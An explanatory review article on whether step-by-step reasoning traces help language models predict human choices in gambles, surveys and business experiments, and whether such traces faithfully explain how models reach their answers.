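# Step-by-step reasoning in language models: predicting human choices and explaining model outputs

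## What are step-by-step reasoning, prediction and explanation here?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Since about 2022, users have often had these models write out some working before giving an answer. This working is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace ("trace" for short). Researchers first used it to improve answers to arithmetic and logic problems. Psychologists and economists have since tried using it to predict what people will choose in bets, surveys and games.

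A reasoning trace might make a forecast of people's choices more accurate. Because the trace is in ordinary English, it might also help a scientist learn why people choose as they do. A third claim, easily confused with the second, is that the trace shows how the model arrived at its forecast. These claims are separate, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### How a written trace enters the answer

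A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again. If the model writes out reasoning steps, every later run can use them along with the prompt.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bet in which option A pays $27 for certain and option B pays $25 with probability 0.9 and $92 with probability 0.1. The model has to predict what percentage of people will take each option. If it must answer directly, with no intermediate text, it has to do any multiplying or weighing behind the first digit of its percentage in one run over the question.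 If it may write steps first, it can write that 0.9 × 25 = 22.50, that 0.1 × 92 = 9.20, and that the sum is 31.70. The run that produces the percentage then has the 31.70 available as text.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model has the same number of layers for every question, so a single run can carry out only a limited number of operations one after another, however hard the question is. A search that must continue until it finds something will not in general fit in one run. Written steps get round this limit because each one stores a partial result for the next run to use. In an idealised setting, a transformer (the usual design for these models) that may write *t* steps can reproduce any computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This theorem doesn't show that a particular model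 uses its steps that way, and a large model may well be able to do two multiplications and an addition in a single run.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) popularized the name "chain of thought". The method used only prompting. In most of the arithmetic tests, the prompt gave eight worked examples with their steps written out, followed by a new question, and the model answered in the same format. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, the largest models more than doubled their score. On problems that needed only one step, the gain was very small or negative. Small models did worse than before, producing fluent but illogical steps.

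They also tried to find out why it worked. In one variant the model wrote only dots, one for each character in the equation it needed, which gave it extra runs without content. In another it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither variant did noticeably better than answering directly, so for those models it seems to have mattered that the steps had content and came first. The models of 2022 are weak by present standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the design, changing the trace to see whether the answer changes.

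Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a long trace of their steps without being asked. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the score depends only on the final answer, training rewards traces that lead to good answers and puts no direct pressure on them to describe anything accurately.

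Researchers can isolate the effect of the steps by prompting the same model with and without them. If they instead compare a reasoning model with an ordinary conversational one, any gap could come from the steps or from other differences in the models' training.

### The gambles and how researchers score a forecast

Much of the evidence on gambles comes from a single dataset, choices13k. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) first described it in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. It contains more than 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems, making it ten times the size of any earlier dataset. In each problem, people choose between two gambles. Most problems show both the payoffs and the probabilities, a setup psychologists call risky choice. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, give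 the exact count as 13,006 problems and used 9,831, excluding those that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Models have to predict the share of answers that went to each option, which the dataset records.

The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, reproduces the wording of one question, which describes two gambling machines and asks the worker to choose one to get as many dollars as possible. The worker keeps 10% of the result as a bonus, or gets no bonus if the result is negative. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the payment depended on one gamble picked at random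 at the end. Workers therefore couldn't lose their own money, which matters when a trace attributes one of these choices to a fear of losses.

The simplest theory of such choices is expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability: V = Σ xᵢpᵢ, where xᵢ is a payoff and pᵢ its probability. For the gamble above, this gives $22.50 + $9.20 = $31.70, which is $4.70 more than the sure sum. Someone who cared only about the long-run average would take the gamble every time.

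Yet many people take the sure sum in a choice like this. They may dislike uncertainty as such, they may have noticed that nine times out of ten the gamble pays $2 less than the sure $27, or they may not have done the multiplication. Bourgin and colleagues give a starker example, in which people choose between a coin flip to win or lose $100 and a certain $0. The two options have the same expected value, and most people prefer the certain $0.

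Researchers usually score a set of forecasts by mean squared error (MSE), the average over all problems of the squared gap between the predicted share and the observed share. If a model predicts that 60% of people will take the sure sum and 70% do, that problem contributes 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Lower scores are better, and the square root of the MSE gives the size of a typical miss, so an MSE of 0.01 means a typical miss of ten percentage points. For comparison, Peterson and colleagues built a model from classic theories of choice and fitted it to choices13k. Zhu and colleagues quote its MSE as 0.0113, a typical miss of about eleven points. No model could remove all of that error, because the share among fifteen or twenty people is itself a rough estimate.

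The other common score is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the predicted shares rise and fall along with the observed ones. A model can do well on one score and poorly on the other, so readers need both. Suppose that in three problems 40%, 50% and 60% of people choose the gamble. A model that answers 50% every time has a very low MSE, about 0.007, even though its forecasts don't distinguish popular gambles from unpopular ones. Its correlation is undefined because its forecasts never vary. A model that answers 0%, 50% and 100% has a perfect correlation of 1 but an MSE sixteen times as large.

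On the 9,831 problems that Liu and colleagues used, human choices correlate at only 0.48 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. When prompted to reason first, the language models they tested predicted that people would follow the rule much more closely than they do.

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared choices13k, which was collected online, with a smaller set of gambles from university laboratories. A neural network fitted to the laboratory choices predicted new laboratory problems with an MSE of 0.0053, but its error on choices13k was about five times higher, at 0.0277. The online choices were closer to 50/50, even where one gamble was plainly better than the other. When the team added noise to the network's predictions, treating some participants as guessing, the error on choices13k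 fell to 0.0153, and the noise accounted for more than half of the discrepancy between the datasets. A good score on choices13k therefore depends partly on predicting careless or hesitant responses, and a reasoning trace that attributes a 60/40 split to the psychology of risk may be explaining what is, to a fair extent, noise.

### Predicting, simulating and resembling

A claim that a model "chooses like people" can rest on any of three tests. Zhu and colleagues have the model predict choices by telling it that it is a knowledgeable psychological theorist and asking what percentage of people will take each option. Liu and colleagues also ask for predictions, both of one participant's choice and of the overall proportions, but in a separate task they have the model simulate a participant by making the decision itself in that person's place. *SimBench* goes further in its default prompt for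 choices13k, which describes the model as a Mechanical Turk worker.

A model can also resemble people in the choices it makes for itself, without being asked to imitate them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested this by giving the same choices between gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Among the leading commercial and open models, the reasoning models' choices closely matched those of an expected-value calculator, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, while the conversational models' correlations were below 0.5. Neither kind was much like the human participants, and the closest match, a small Claude model, had a correlation of 0.42 with them. Comparisons between closely related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained the difference between the two groups. The results come from variations on just three pairs of gambles, which Ge and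 colleagues think were the kind that brings out human departures from expected value, so the 0.42 shouldn't be taken as a general measure of likeness.

It also doesn't show that reasoning models are bad at predicting people. A model that would itself take the $31.70 gamble every time might still correctly estimate that most people won't, just as an actuary who would never buy a lottery ticket can forecast ticket sales. Simulating people is harder to distinguish from resembling them, because Liu and colleagues' simulation prompt only asks what "you" would choose, and the answer depends heavily on how the model interprets "you".

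### Two things a trace could explain

Suppose a model is asked about the $27 problem and writes, "People dislike risk, so I estimate 60% for the sure sum." The 60% is a forecast, which can be judged against the observed share of participants who took the sure sum. "People dislike risk" is a claim about why those participants took it. The word "so" makes a claim about the model, that it reached 60% by considering people's dislike of risk.

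Any of these can fail without the others. Perhaps the participants did dislike risk, but the model produced 60% because figures near 60 often follow questions of this form in its training text, and the sentence about risk had no influence on the number. The trace then describes the participants correctly but not how the model reached its forecast. Or the model may have relied on risk aversion, while the participants took the $27 because the gamble would usually have paid $2 less. In that case the trace is wrong only about the participants. The forecast could be exactly right in both cases, with the same MSE.

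Researchers treat reasoning traces as possible explanations of human choices and of the model's own answers, though seldom both in the same paper. Zhu and colleagues propose reading the trace as a verbal account of the cognitive mechanisms behind human choices, and so as a theory of the participants. Wei and colleagues had earlier described it as a window on how the model might have reached its answer, but added that nobody could yet fully characterise the underlying computations. Testing the claim about people requires experiments on people, such as removing the risk from a gamble and checking whether their choices shift as the explanation implies. Testing the claim about the model requires altering its prompt or trace and checking how the answer responds. Accurate prediction can't replace either test. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) similarly argues that when models make choices themselves,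 agreement with human choices does not, on its own, establish that the same mechanism produces both.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, did much to clarify the established vocabulary for the claim about the model. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a human reader. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they thought a plausible but unfaithful one might be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, reads a persuasive explanation, and believes it describes how the program actually reached its forecast.

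Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. A demonstrable benefit to users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

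They were writing before traces were common, about highlighted words and explanations composed after the fact. A trace comes before the answer and can influence it, so it has a chance of being faithful that an explanation written afterward lacks. But a model can easily write a plausible trace, because it has learned from human writing, which is full of the reasons people give for what they do. The same caution applies to the claim about people. A psychologist who finds "people dislike risk" convincing has judged it plausible but hasn't yet tested it.

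Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation simpler than the process it describes leaves something out, so there will always be an input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or even input. For example, a trace about disliking risk might describe fairly well how a model handles bets with a sure option, but not how it handles other bets.

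## Does thinking first help a model predict choices between gambles?

Reasoning first tends to make a model better at telling popular gambles from unpopular ones. It improves the model's estimate of how popular each gamble is much less, and in some tests it has made that estimate worse. Most of the evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested language models from 2024 on the same 9,831 problems from the choices13k dataset, with and without reasoning.

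### Forecasts with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues had models predict one participant's choice, predict the percentage of participants who chose each gamble, and simulate a participant. They got direct answers by telling the model to reply with only a letter or only the percentages, and reasoned answers by asking it to think step by step first. GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3 did every task both ways. Claude 3 Opus cost too much for that, so it only predicted single participants' choices, with reasoning.

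The table gives the results for that single-participant task. An answer of "A" counts as a forecast that 100% of people choose A. Where the researchers asked the same question many times, the forecast is the percentage of replies that were A.

| Model | Correlation with people, direct → reasoned | MSE, direct → reasoned | Correlation with expected value, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.128 → 0.197 | 0.18 → 0.57 |
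| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.114 → 0.163 | 0.34 → 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.137 → 0.160 | 0.41 → 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.199 → 0.164 | 0.28 → 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | reasoned only: 0.58 | reasoned only: 0.171 | reasoned only: 0.76 |

With reasoning, the correlation with human choices rose for all four models tested with and without it, but the error also rose for every model except GPT-4o. The last column suggests that reasoning led GPT-4o to predict the option with the higher expected value almost every time. When two sets of predictions are plain A-or-B choices, the MSE between them is the fraction of problems on which they differ. GPT-4o's reasoned forecasts had an MSE of 0.028 against the rule of always taking the higher expected value, so they departed from it on fewer than 3% of problems. People departed from it on 26%, a figure that appears to count the majority's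 choice in each problem as the human answer.

Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually treats probabilities correctly but sometimes ignores them and weights every outcome equally. In the earlier example of a sure $27 against a gamble paying $25 or $92, ignoring the probabilities would make the gamble seem worth $58.50 instead of $31.70. Reasoning seems to have removed this kind of mistake, and with it much of the disagreement with expected value.

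The results were similar in simulation, where GPT-4-Turbo made the choices itself. Reasoning raised the correlation between its choices and people's from 0.58 to 0.62, but it also raised the mean squared error (MSE) from 0.141 to 0.164.

### How a forecast can rank better and miss by more

All-or-nothing forecasts can correlate strongly with the true shares and still have a high MSE, like the 0%, 50% and 100% forecasts in the earlier example. If the true shares in four problems are 65%, 60%, 40% and 35%, forecasting 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% gives a correlation of about 0.98 but an MSE of 0.141, which means a typical miss of 38 percentage points. Always forecasting 50% gives an MSE of only 0.016.

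Changing those confident answers to 60%, 60%, 40% and 40% would leave the correlation unchanged and cut the MSE to about 0.001, so the error came from overconfidence.

The published figures make it possible to estimate how badly this affected the real forecasts. If forecasts are all 0% or 100%, with about half of each, and the human shares average 50%, then

MSE = s² + 0.25 − rs,

where r is the correlation and s is the standard deviation of the human shares, a measure of how far they spread around 50%. GPT-4o's reasoned forecasts had an r of 0.616 and an MSE of 0.164, which gives an s of about 0.21. The figures for the other large models give values up to about 0.22. (The equation has a second solution, near 0.4 for GPT-4o, but that would require people to be close to unanimous on most problems, and they weren't.)

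Always predicting 50% would give an MSE of s², or about 0.05. Every forecast in the table had a higher MSE, with or without reasoning.

A researcher with human data could still make some use of the correlations. Stretching or shrinking a set of forecasts can reduce its MSE to s²(1 − r²) at best. For GPT-4-Turbo, this minimum is roughly 0.032 for the direct answers and 0.029 for the reasoned ones. For GPT-4o, it falls from about 0.038 to 0.030. Reasoning therefore seems to have added some useful information, though not much for GPT-4-Turbo, and both models' errors remain well above the 0.0113 of Peterson and colleagues' model.

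### One reasoned answer against many direct ones

The rise in error in the table comes partly from how Liu and colleagues collected the answers. For the Llama models and GPT-4-Turbo, they averaged between 15 and 33 direct answers to each problem, generated with some randomness in the wording. In a trial on 1,000 decisions, reasoned answers were the same every time, so they collected only one reasoned answer per problem.

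Averaging lowers the error even if the model knows nothing more. Let p be the share of people choosing A, and q the probability that the model answers A. The expected squared error of a forecast averaged over n answers is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n.

If 60% of people choose A and the model answers A 60% of the time, the expected squared error is 0.24 for a single answer and 0.012 for an average of 20 answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose error fell with reasoning, and also the only one that gave a single answer both with and without reasoning.

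Averaging more reasoned answers wouldn't have helped, since they didn't vary. But this lack of variation may not have been a fault. If 60% of people choose A, the best guess about any one person is A, so the best answer is the same every time. It is a bad forecast only if a researcher takes it to mean that 100% of people choose A.

Liu and colleagues note that GPT-4o's single direct answers probably correlated less with human choices because they were noisy, so some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.61 may have little to do with reasoning. They also repeated the task with prompts that gave the participant's age and sex, apparently on about a thousand problems. The correlation was then 0.50 to 0.53 for direct answers and 0.53 to 0.55 for reasoned ones, a gain of at most 0.03.

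The task that asks for percentages is a fairer test, because the models gave one answer with reasoning and one without, and could predict that people would split between the gambles. GPT-4-Turbo clearly improved with reasoning, as its correlation with human choices rose from 0.48 to 0.62 and its MSE fell from 0.195 to 0.120. Llama 3 8B improved slightly but was still poor, with a correlation of 0.18. Llama 3 70B got worse on both measures, and its correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.10. The 0.10 is a little hard to believe, because the same forecasts correlated 0.84 with expected value.

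GPT-4o's direct and reasoned answers can't be compared on this task because the figures printed for its direct answers appear to be a copying error. They match, to four decimal places, the figures for Llama 3 70B's reasoned answers on the single-participant task. With reasoning, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.58 and an MSE of 0.128.

On the fairer test, reasoning helped one model a lot, helped another slightly and hurt a third. Even the best result, GPT-4-Turbo's 0.120, is more than twice the error of always answering 50%, and it means a typical miss of 35 percentage points. The models were still overconfident when asked for percentages.

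The wording of the prompts may have contributed. They described each person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". This closely follows the instructions that the real participants read, but it encourages a model that reasons from it to calculate expected value. Participants also could not lose money, so anyone trying to maximise their actual bonus should have treated every loss as zero. A coin flip to win or lose $100 has an expected value of $0 as stated, but the average bonus, at 10% of any winnings, is $5. Some of the human "irrationality" in these comparisons may therefore be a sensible response to how the study paid participants.

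Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what a monkey would choose. When the model reasoned first, its predictions for monkeys were less rational than its predictions for people described by age and sex, correlating 0.87 with expected value rather than about 0.97. The predictions for monkeys also matched human choices better, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with no higher than 0.55 for the predictions for people.

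This result shows that a model can reason step by step without predicting that people will maximize expected value, and that one word in the prompt can change how rational it predicts people will be. Predicting less rational choices moved GPT-4o's forecasts closer to people's actual choices, but that doesn't show that the model had learned how people depart from expected value.

### Working back from choices to preferences

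Reasoning helped far more when Liu and colleagues gave the models a choice someone had made and asked them to infer that person's preferences. They took the task from a 2017 study by the psychologists Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item.

If someone takes a bag containing one black candy over a bag containing a red and a blue one, that is good evidence that they like black candies. Taking the same bag when it is the only one on offer is no evidence of this. Another version replaced the candies with electric shocks, where choosing one shock over two is weak evidence of which shock the person minds least.

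Psychologists usually model such inferences with Bayes' rule. They start by assuming that people are more likely to choose options with higher utility, meaning options they value more. If Uⱼ is the total utility of the items in option j, the probability of choosing it is

P(choose j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of utilities given the observed choice. A set becomes more probable if it would have made that choice likely. The average utility of the black candy across these sets, weighted by their probabilities, can serve as the measure of how much the person likes it.

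People's rankings in the candy version correlated 0.98 with this model. People are thus quite good at reasoning about others as if they were rational, regardless of how they behave when offered a gamble themselves.

The language models could not rank all 47 choices at once, so they compared them two at a time, for 1,081 pairs. GPT-4o's ranking of the candy choices correlated 0.65 with people's without reasoning and 0.97 with it. Every other model also improved, and in the harder version with shocks GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.87. In the shock version, the language models' rankings were closer to people's than to the rational model's, so they seem to reflect something about human judgment beyond the rational model's formula.

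The models' tendency to expect rational choices made their forecasts of gambles less accurate, but it helped here because the human answers being predicted were close to rational. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are aligned with how people expect others to act, not with how people do act. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly by asking people to predict choices in the choices13k gambles. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others' choices to be closer to expected value than those choices are. It is still unknown whether people overestimate one another's rationality as much as GPT-4o did.

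### Choices between sooner and later rewards

An early study of choices between sooner and later rewards found that reasoning made a model's choices more like people's. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants and choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. They varied the delay and the implied interest rate and asked in 22 languages. The study tested simulation, since the models made the choices themselves.

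GPT-4 took the later reward 16% of the time when it answered directly and 34.5% of the time when it explained its thinking first. Its choices also responded more to the interest rate when it explained its thinking. GPT-3.5, tested only with direct answers, took the later reward equally often whether the rate was 5% or 200% a year.

To compare the models with people, Goli and Singh estimated a discount rate δ, which measures how quickly a reward loses value as it recedes into the future. A reward of r tokens that arrives d months after the earlier one is worth

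r / (1 + δ)^(d/12).

In a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and 2,000 in thirteen months, someone with a discount rate of 0.28, a figure from one of the cited human studies, would value the later reward at about 1,560 tokens and wait for it. GPT-4's estimated rate was around 2 without reasoning and 1.3 with it. Even at 1.3, the later reward is worth only 870 tokens, so the model would usually take the 1,000.

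All of the human studies that Goli and Singh use for comparison estimated rates below 1, so reasoning made GPT-4 more like people but left it much less patient than they are. This comparison is looser than the one with choices13k because the human figures come from separate experiments with different participants and amounts of money. Goli and Singh add that asking people to explain their decisions can change those decisions too, so a model that explains its choice may not be comparable with people who only made one.

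In both studies, reasoning made the models more responsive to the numbers they were given. With time preference, GPT-4's direct answers were far more impatient than people's, so a shift towards patience brought them closer to people's. With the gambles, reasoning moved the forecasts past people's actual choices and close to expected value.

### What is known about newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Liu and colleagues' prediction test on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest is *SimBench*, which includes 500 choices13k problems and asks 2025 models for percentages. It found that extra reasoning barely changed their scores, but those scores are averages over 20 datasets, most of which have nothing to do with gambles. Today's much stronger models may not forecast as badly as GPT-4o did, but their improvement at mathematics does not show that they have improved at this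 task.

The newer studies mostly look at what models choose for themselves. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3, a small open model, a sure sum or a chance of a larger one. With its thinking mode on, the model switched abruptly from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. It showed almost none of the distortion of probabilities that psychologists find in people. When the prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. The prompt moved the model away from expected value, but much further than fear moves people, who become more cautious without refusing every bet.

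*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted a simple rule to models' choices, in which a model becomes more likely to gamble as the gamble's expected value rises above the sure sum. The rule correctly predicted 83.5% of GPT-5.2's choices in one condition. It correctly predicted 66% of the older GPT-4o-mini's choices, and fitted them worse than assuming that the model gambled at its usual rate.

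In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models' choices towards expected value, but asking for a longer mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. The experiment did not separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning first.

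These results don't establish how well newer models predict people, and results from prompted models don't show what training can do. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on human choices, risk aversion appeared in its reasoning traces nearly as often as expected value.

### Do direct answers really contain no reasoning?

All of these comparisons assume that a model told to answer directly does so. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that this is often false. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons it examined, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning.

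The researchers gave 29 open models questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge under three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, the researchers asked for only the final answer, as most studies do. In the third, they forced a direct answer by writing the beginning of the answer themselves and, in most of the tests, cutting the model off after 16 more tokens.

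When asked only for the final answer to a school mathematics problem, the models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time. About 63% of those long replies contained a genuine step of reasoning, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. When told not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models still wrote long replies about a third of the time.

If a model reasons at length even when asked for a direct answer, comparing its direct and reasoned answers can hide most of the benefit of reasoning. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode switched off, gained 2.7 percentage points from step-by-step reasoning on competition mathematics compared with when it was asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points compared with when it was forced to. When only asked, the model wrote long replies to 79% of the questions. If those replies were about as accurate as reasoned ones,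 only the other 21% had anything to gain, and 21% of 16.0 is 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

Researchers can therefore no longer rely on the prompt alone to create a "direct answer" condition. They need to force the answer or at least report how long the replies were. Switching from requested to forced answers also reversed which model gained more from reasoning in about one pair of models in five.

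Liu and colleagues also relied on asking for direct answers, but the problem is probably small in their experiment. GPT-4o's direct answers correlated 0.28 with expected value, compared with 0.94 for its reasoned answers. If it had been multiplying payoffs by probabilities before answering directly, the two correlations should have been similar. Any reasoning in the direct-answer condition would have made the two conditions more alike, so the true effect of reasoning on the forecasts would be larger than the one reported.

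Ariel and colleagues did not test predictions about people, so the details of their findings may not apply here. On the general-knowledge questions, where reasoning helped little, the length of a reply was no longer a good sign that it contained reasoning. Reasoning should be easier to detect in replies about gambles, because the answer is only a letter or a pair of percentages, and any reasoning would make the reply noticeably longer.

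Repeating the experiment on the best current models would be harder. Researchers can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers, so they would have to ask for a direct answer, which the model might still reason about first, or write the start of the reply themselves. Starting the reply and cutting it short can change how some models answer.

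## When does reasoning help or hurt with surveys, games and repeated decisions?

Results for gambles may not carry over to surveys and games. A model can calculate a gamble's expected value, but most survey questions have no correct answer of that kind, and the best move in a game depends on what other players do. In most available tests, reasoning first has made little difference to how well models match people's answers. When it did, it mainly shifted the model's average answer, which helps only if the shift is toward people's average.

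### Twenty datasets and one score

The broadest study is *SimBench*, which tested 45 models on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. Some questions ask what people would do, for example in a gamble or a moral dilemma. Others ask people to describe themselves, rate a joke or answer a factual question. The human participants came from more than 130 countries. Chat models had to state what percentage of a group would give each answer.

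The benchmark uses total variation distance to measure how far a forecast is from people's real answers. This is the share of answers that would have to move from one option to another for the two to match. The score compares it with the distance of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same percentage:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the forecast from people ÷ distance of a uniform guess from people).

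Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A uniform guess of 50/50 is 20 percentage points away. A forecast of 80/20 is 10 points away and scores 50. A forecast of 95/5 is 25 points away and scores −25, even though it correctly names the more popular answer. (To avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly, *SimBench* divides by the average distance of uniform guesses over a whole dataset, so real scores for single questions differ somewhat from these.)

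The researchers varied the amount of reasoning for four models:

| Model | Comparison | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no trace, or up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning | 40.80 | 39.46 | −1.34 |
| o4-mini | low or high reasoning effort | 27.77 | 28.99 | +1.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | without or with a step-by-step prompt | 34.55 | 33.11 | −1.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | without or with a step-by-step prompt | 32.89 | 33.16 | +0.27 |

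Two scores rose and two fell, all by less than 1.5 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning was the highest of all 45 models. That score means its forecasts closed about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and people's real answers.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. o4-mini reasoned in both conditions, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 may have written out some reasoning even without the step-by-step prompt, as chat models often do. In an average over 20 datasets, gains on factual questions could also cancel out losses elsewhere.

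Reasoning seemed to make it harder to predict the answers of particular groups, such as people of one religion or age range. *SimBench* tested this on questions where such groups differ a lot. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.13 points lower on these forecasts than on forecasts for the whole population answering the same questions. When it reasoned first, the gap was 4.61 points. The margins of error are about 0.7 points each, so the difference is probably real for this model. A model that reasons about "religious people" might exaggerate what sets them apart, but *SimBench* did not test that explanation.

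Broad knowledge seems to matter more than problem-solving skill for predicting human choices. Across eight models, too few to be conclusive, *SimBench* scores correlated 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, but only 0.48 with results in competition mathematics.

### Other surveys and newer models

No one appears to have published *SimBench* scores for models released in 2026. Other survey tests partly fill this gap, and they don't show a clear benefit from reasoning either.

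Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, comparing a "thinking" version of each, which writes a reasoning trace, with an "instruct" version, which doesn't. The questions covered party preference, immigration, religion and Chinese social media users' reactions to a company's share collapse. When the models had no information about the respondents, the thinking version was further than the instruct version from the real spread of answers in six of eight comparisons. For the larger size, the distance rose from 0.27 (instruct) to 0.48 (thinking) on party preference but fell from 0.26 to 0.17 on religion.

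When the prompt described each respondent, neither version was consistently better at predicting that person's answer. The developer trained the two versions differently, so the differences that did appear may not come from the reasoning traces.

The form of a survey question can affect a model's answers far more than reasoning does. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared asking models for a single answer with asking them for percentages. On the US General Social Survey, the distance between models' and people's answers was 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 for percentages, where 0 is a perfect match. On the World Values Survey, the distance was 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers and about 0.04 for percentages. If a study asks for one answer at a time, a lack of variety in the results may come from the question format and have little to do with reasoning.

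The problem persists in more capable models. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports that when three leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5, simulated participants in 15 social science experiments, their answers matched the spread of people's answers less well than those of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B. In one experiment, the leading models' answers did not vary within a condition.

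The leading models also misjudged the size of experimental effects. Their average error, measured in Cohen's d, was between 1.25 and 3.90, compared with 0.80 for the small model. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so too little variety inflates it. For example, if people's averages are 5.0 and 5.5 and their standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5. A model that gets both averages right but has a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a d of 2.5. The test compared whole models, so it can't show whether reasoning caused the loss of variety.

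### Nine experiments on business decisions

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, looked at the average and the spread separately. They repeated nine laboratory experiments from operations management, the study of decisions such as how much stock to order or what reserve price to set at an auction. They used eleven models, none of them reasoning models, in place of the human participants.

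The researchers measured the gap between models' and people's answers with the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of equal size, this means sorting each set, pairing the numbers in order and averaging the differences. If three people order 6, 10 and 14 units and a model orders 10 all three times, the averages match but the distance is (4 + 0 + 4) ÷ 3, about 2.7.

The models often reproduced the direction of an experiment's main effect, but their answers tended to cluster on a few values. For Llama 70B, the mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance from human answers in four of the nine experiments.

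Zhang and colleagues then added a sentence to Llama 70B's prompts asking it to explain its reasoning first. This brought its answers closer to people's in five experiments but not in the other four. The distance between the model's answers and people's mostly rose or fell with the error in the average answer, while the spread of answers improved in only some experiments. The largest gains usually came at settings that make a model's output very random, where the original prompt had produced extreme answers, so part of the benefit came from removing these nonsensical answers.

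In one experiment, participants run a shop for 25 days. Each widget costs $1, sells for $2 and is worthless the next day, and daily demand is the total of three dice. Some participants pay for their stock with their own money, and others with money from their customers. The source of the money does not change the profit from a given order, but people order more when the money is their own.

Zhang and colleagues report that reasoning brought Llama 70B's orders closer to people's. Its average order rose from 9.197 to 9.957 when it used its own money and from 7.934 to 9.505 when it used customers' money.

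It also brought them closer to the order that maximises expected profit, which is 10 or 11. An eleventh widget sells only if demand is 11 or more. That happens exactly half the time, so the widget brings in $1 on average, the same as it costs.

Reasoning also shrank the difference between the two payment schemes, which the experiment was designed to detect, from 1.26 widgets to 0.45. This would be expected if the model were moving towards the most profitable order, which is the same under both schemes. The prompt encouraged this by telling the model to maximise its balance. Even without the added sentence, the prompt told the model to "think twice" and allowed it 300 words, so the experiment compared more reasoning with less.

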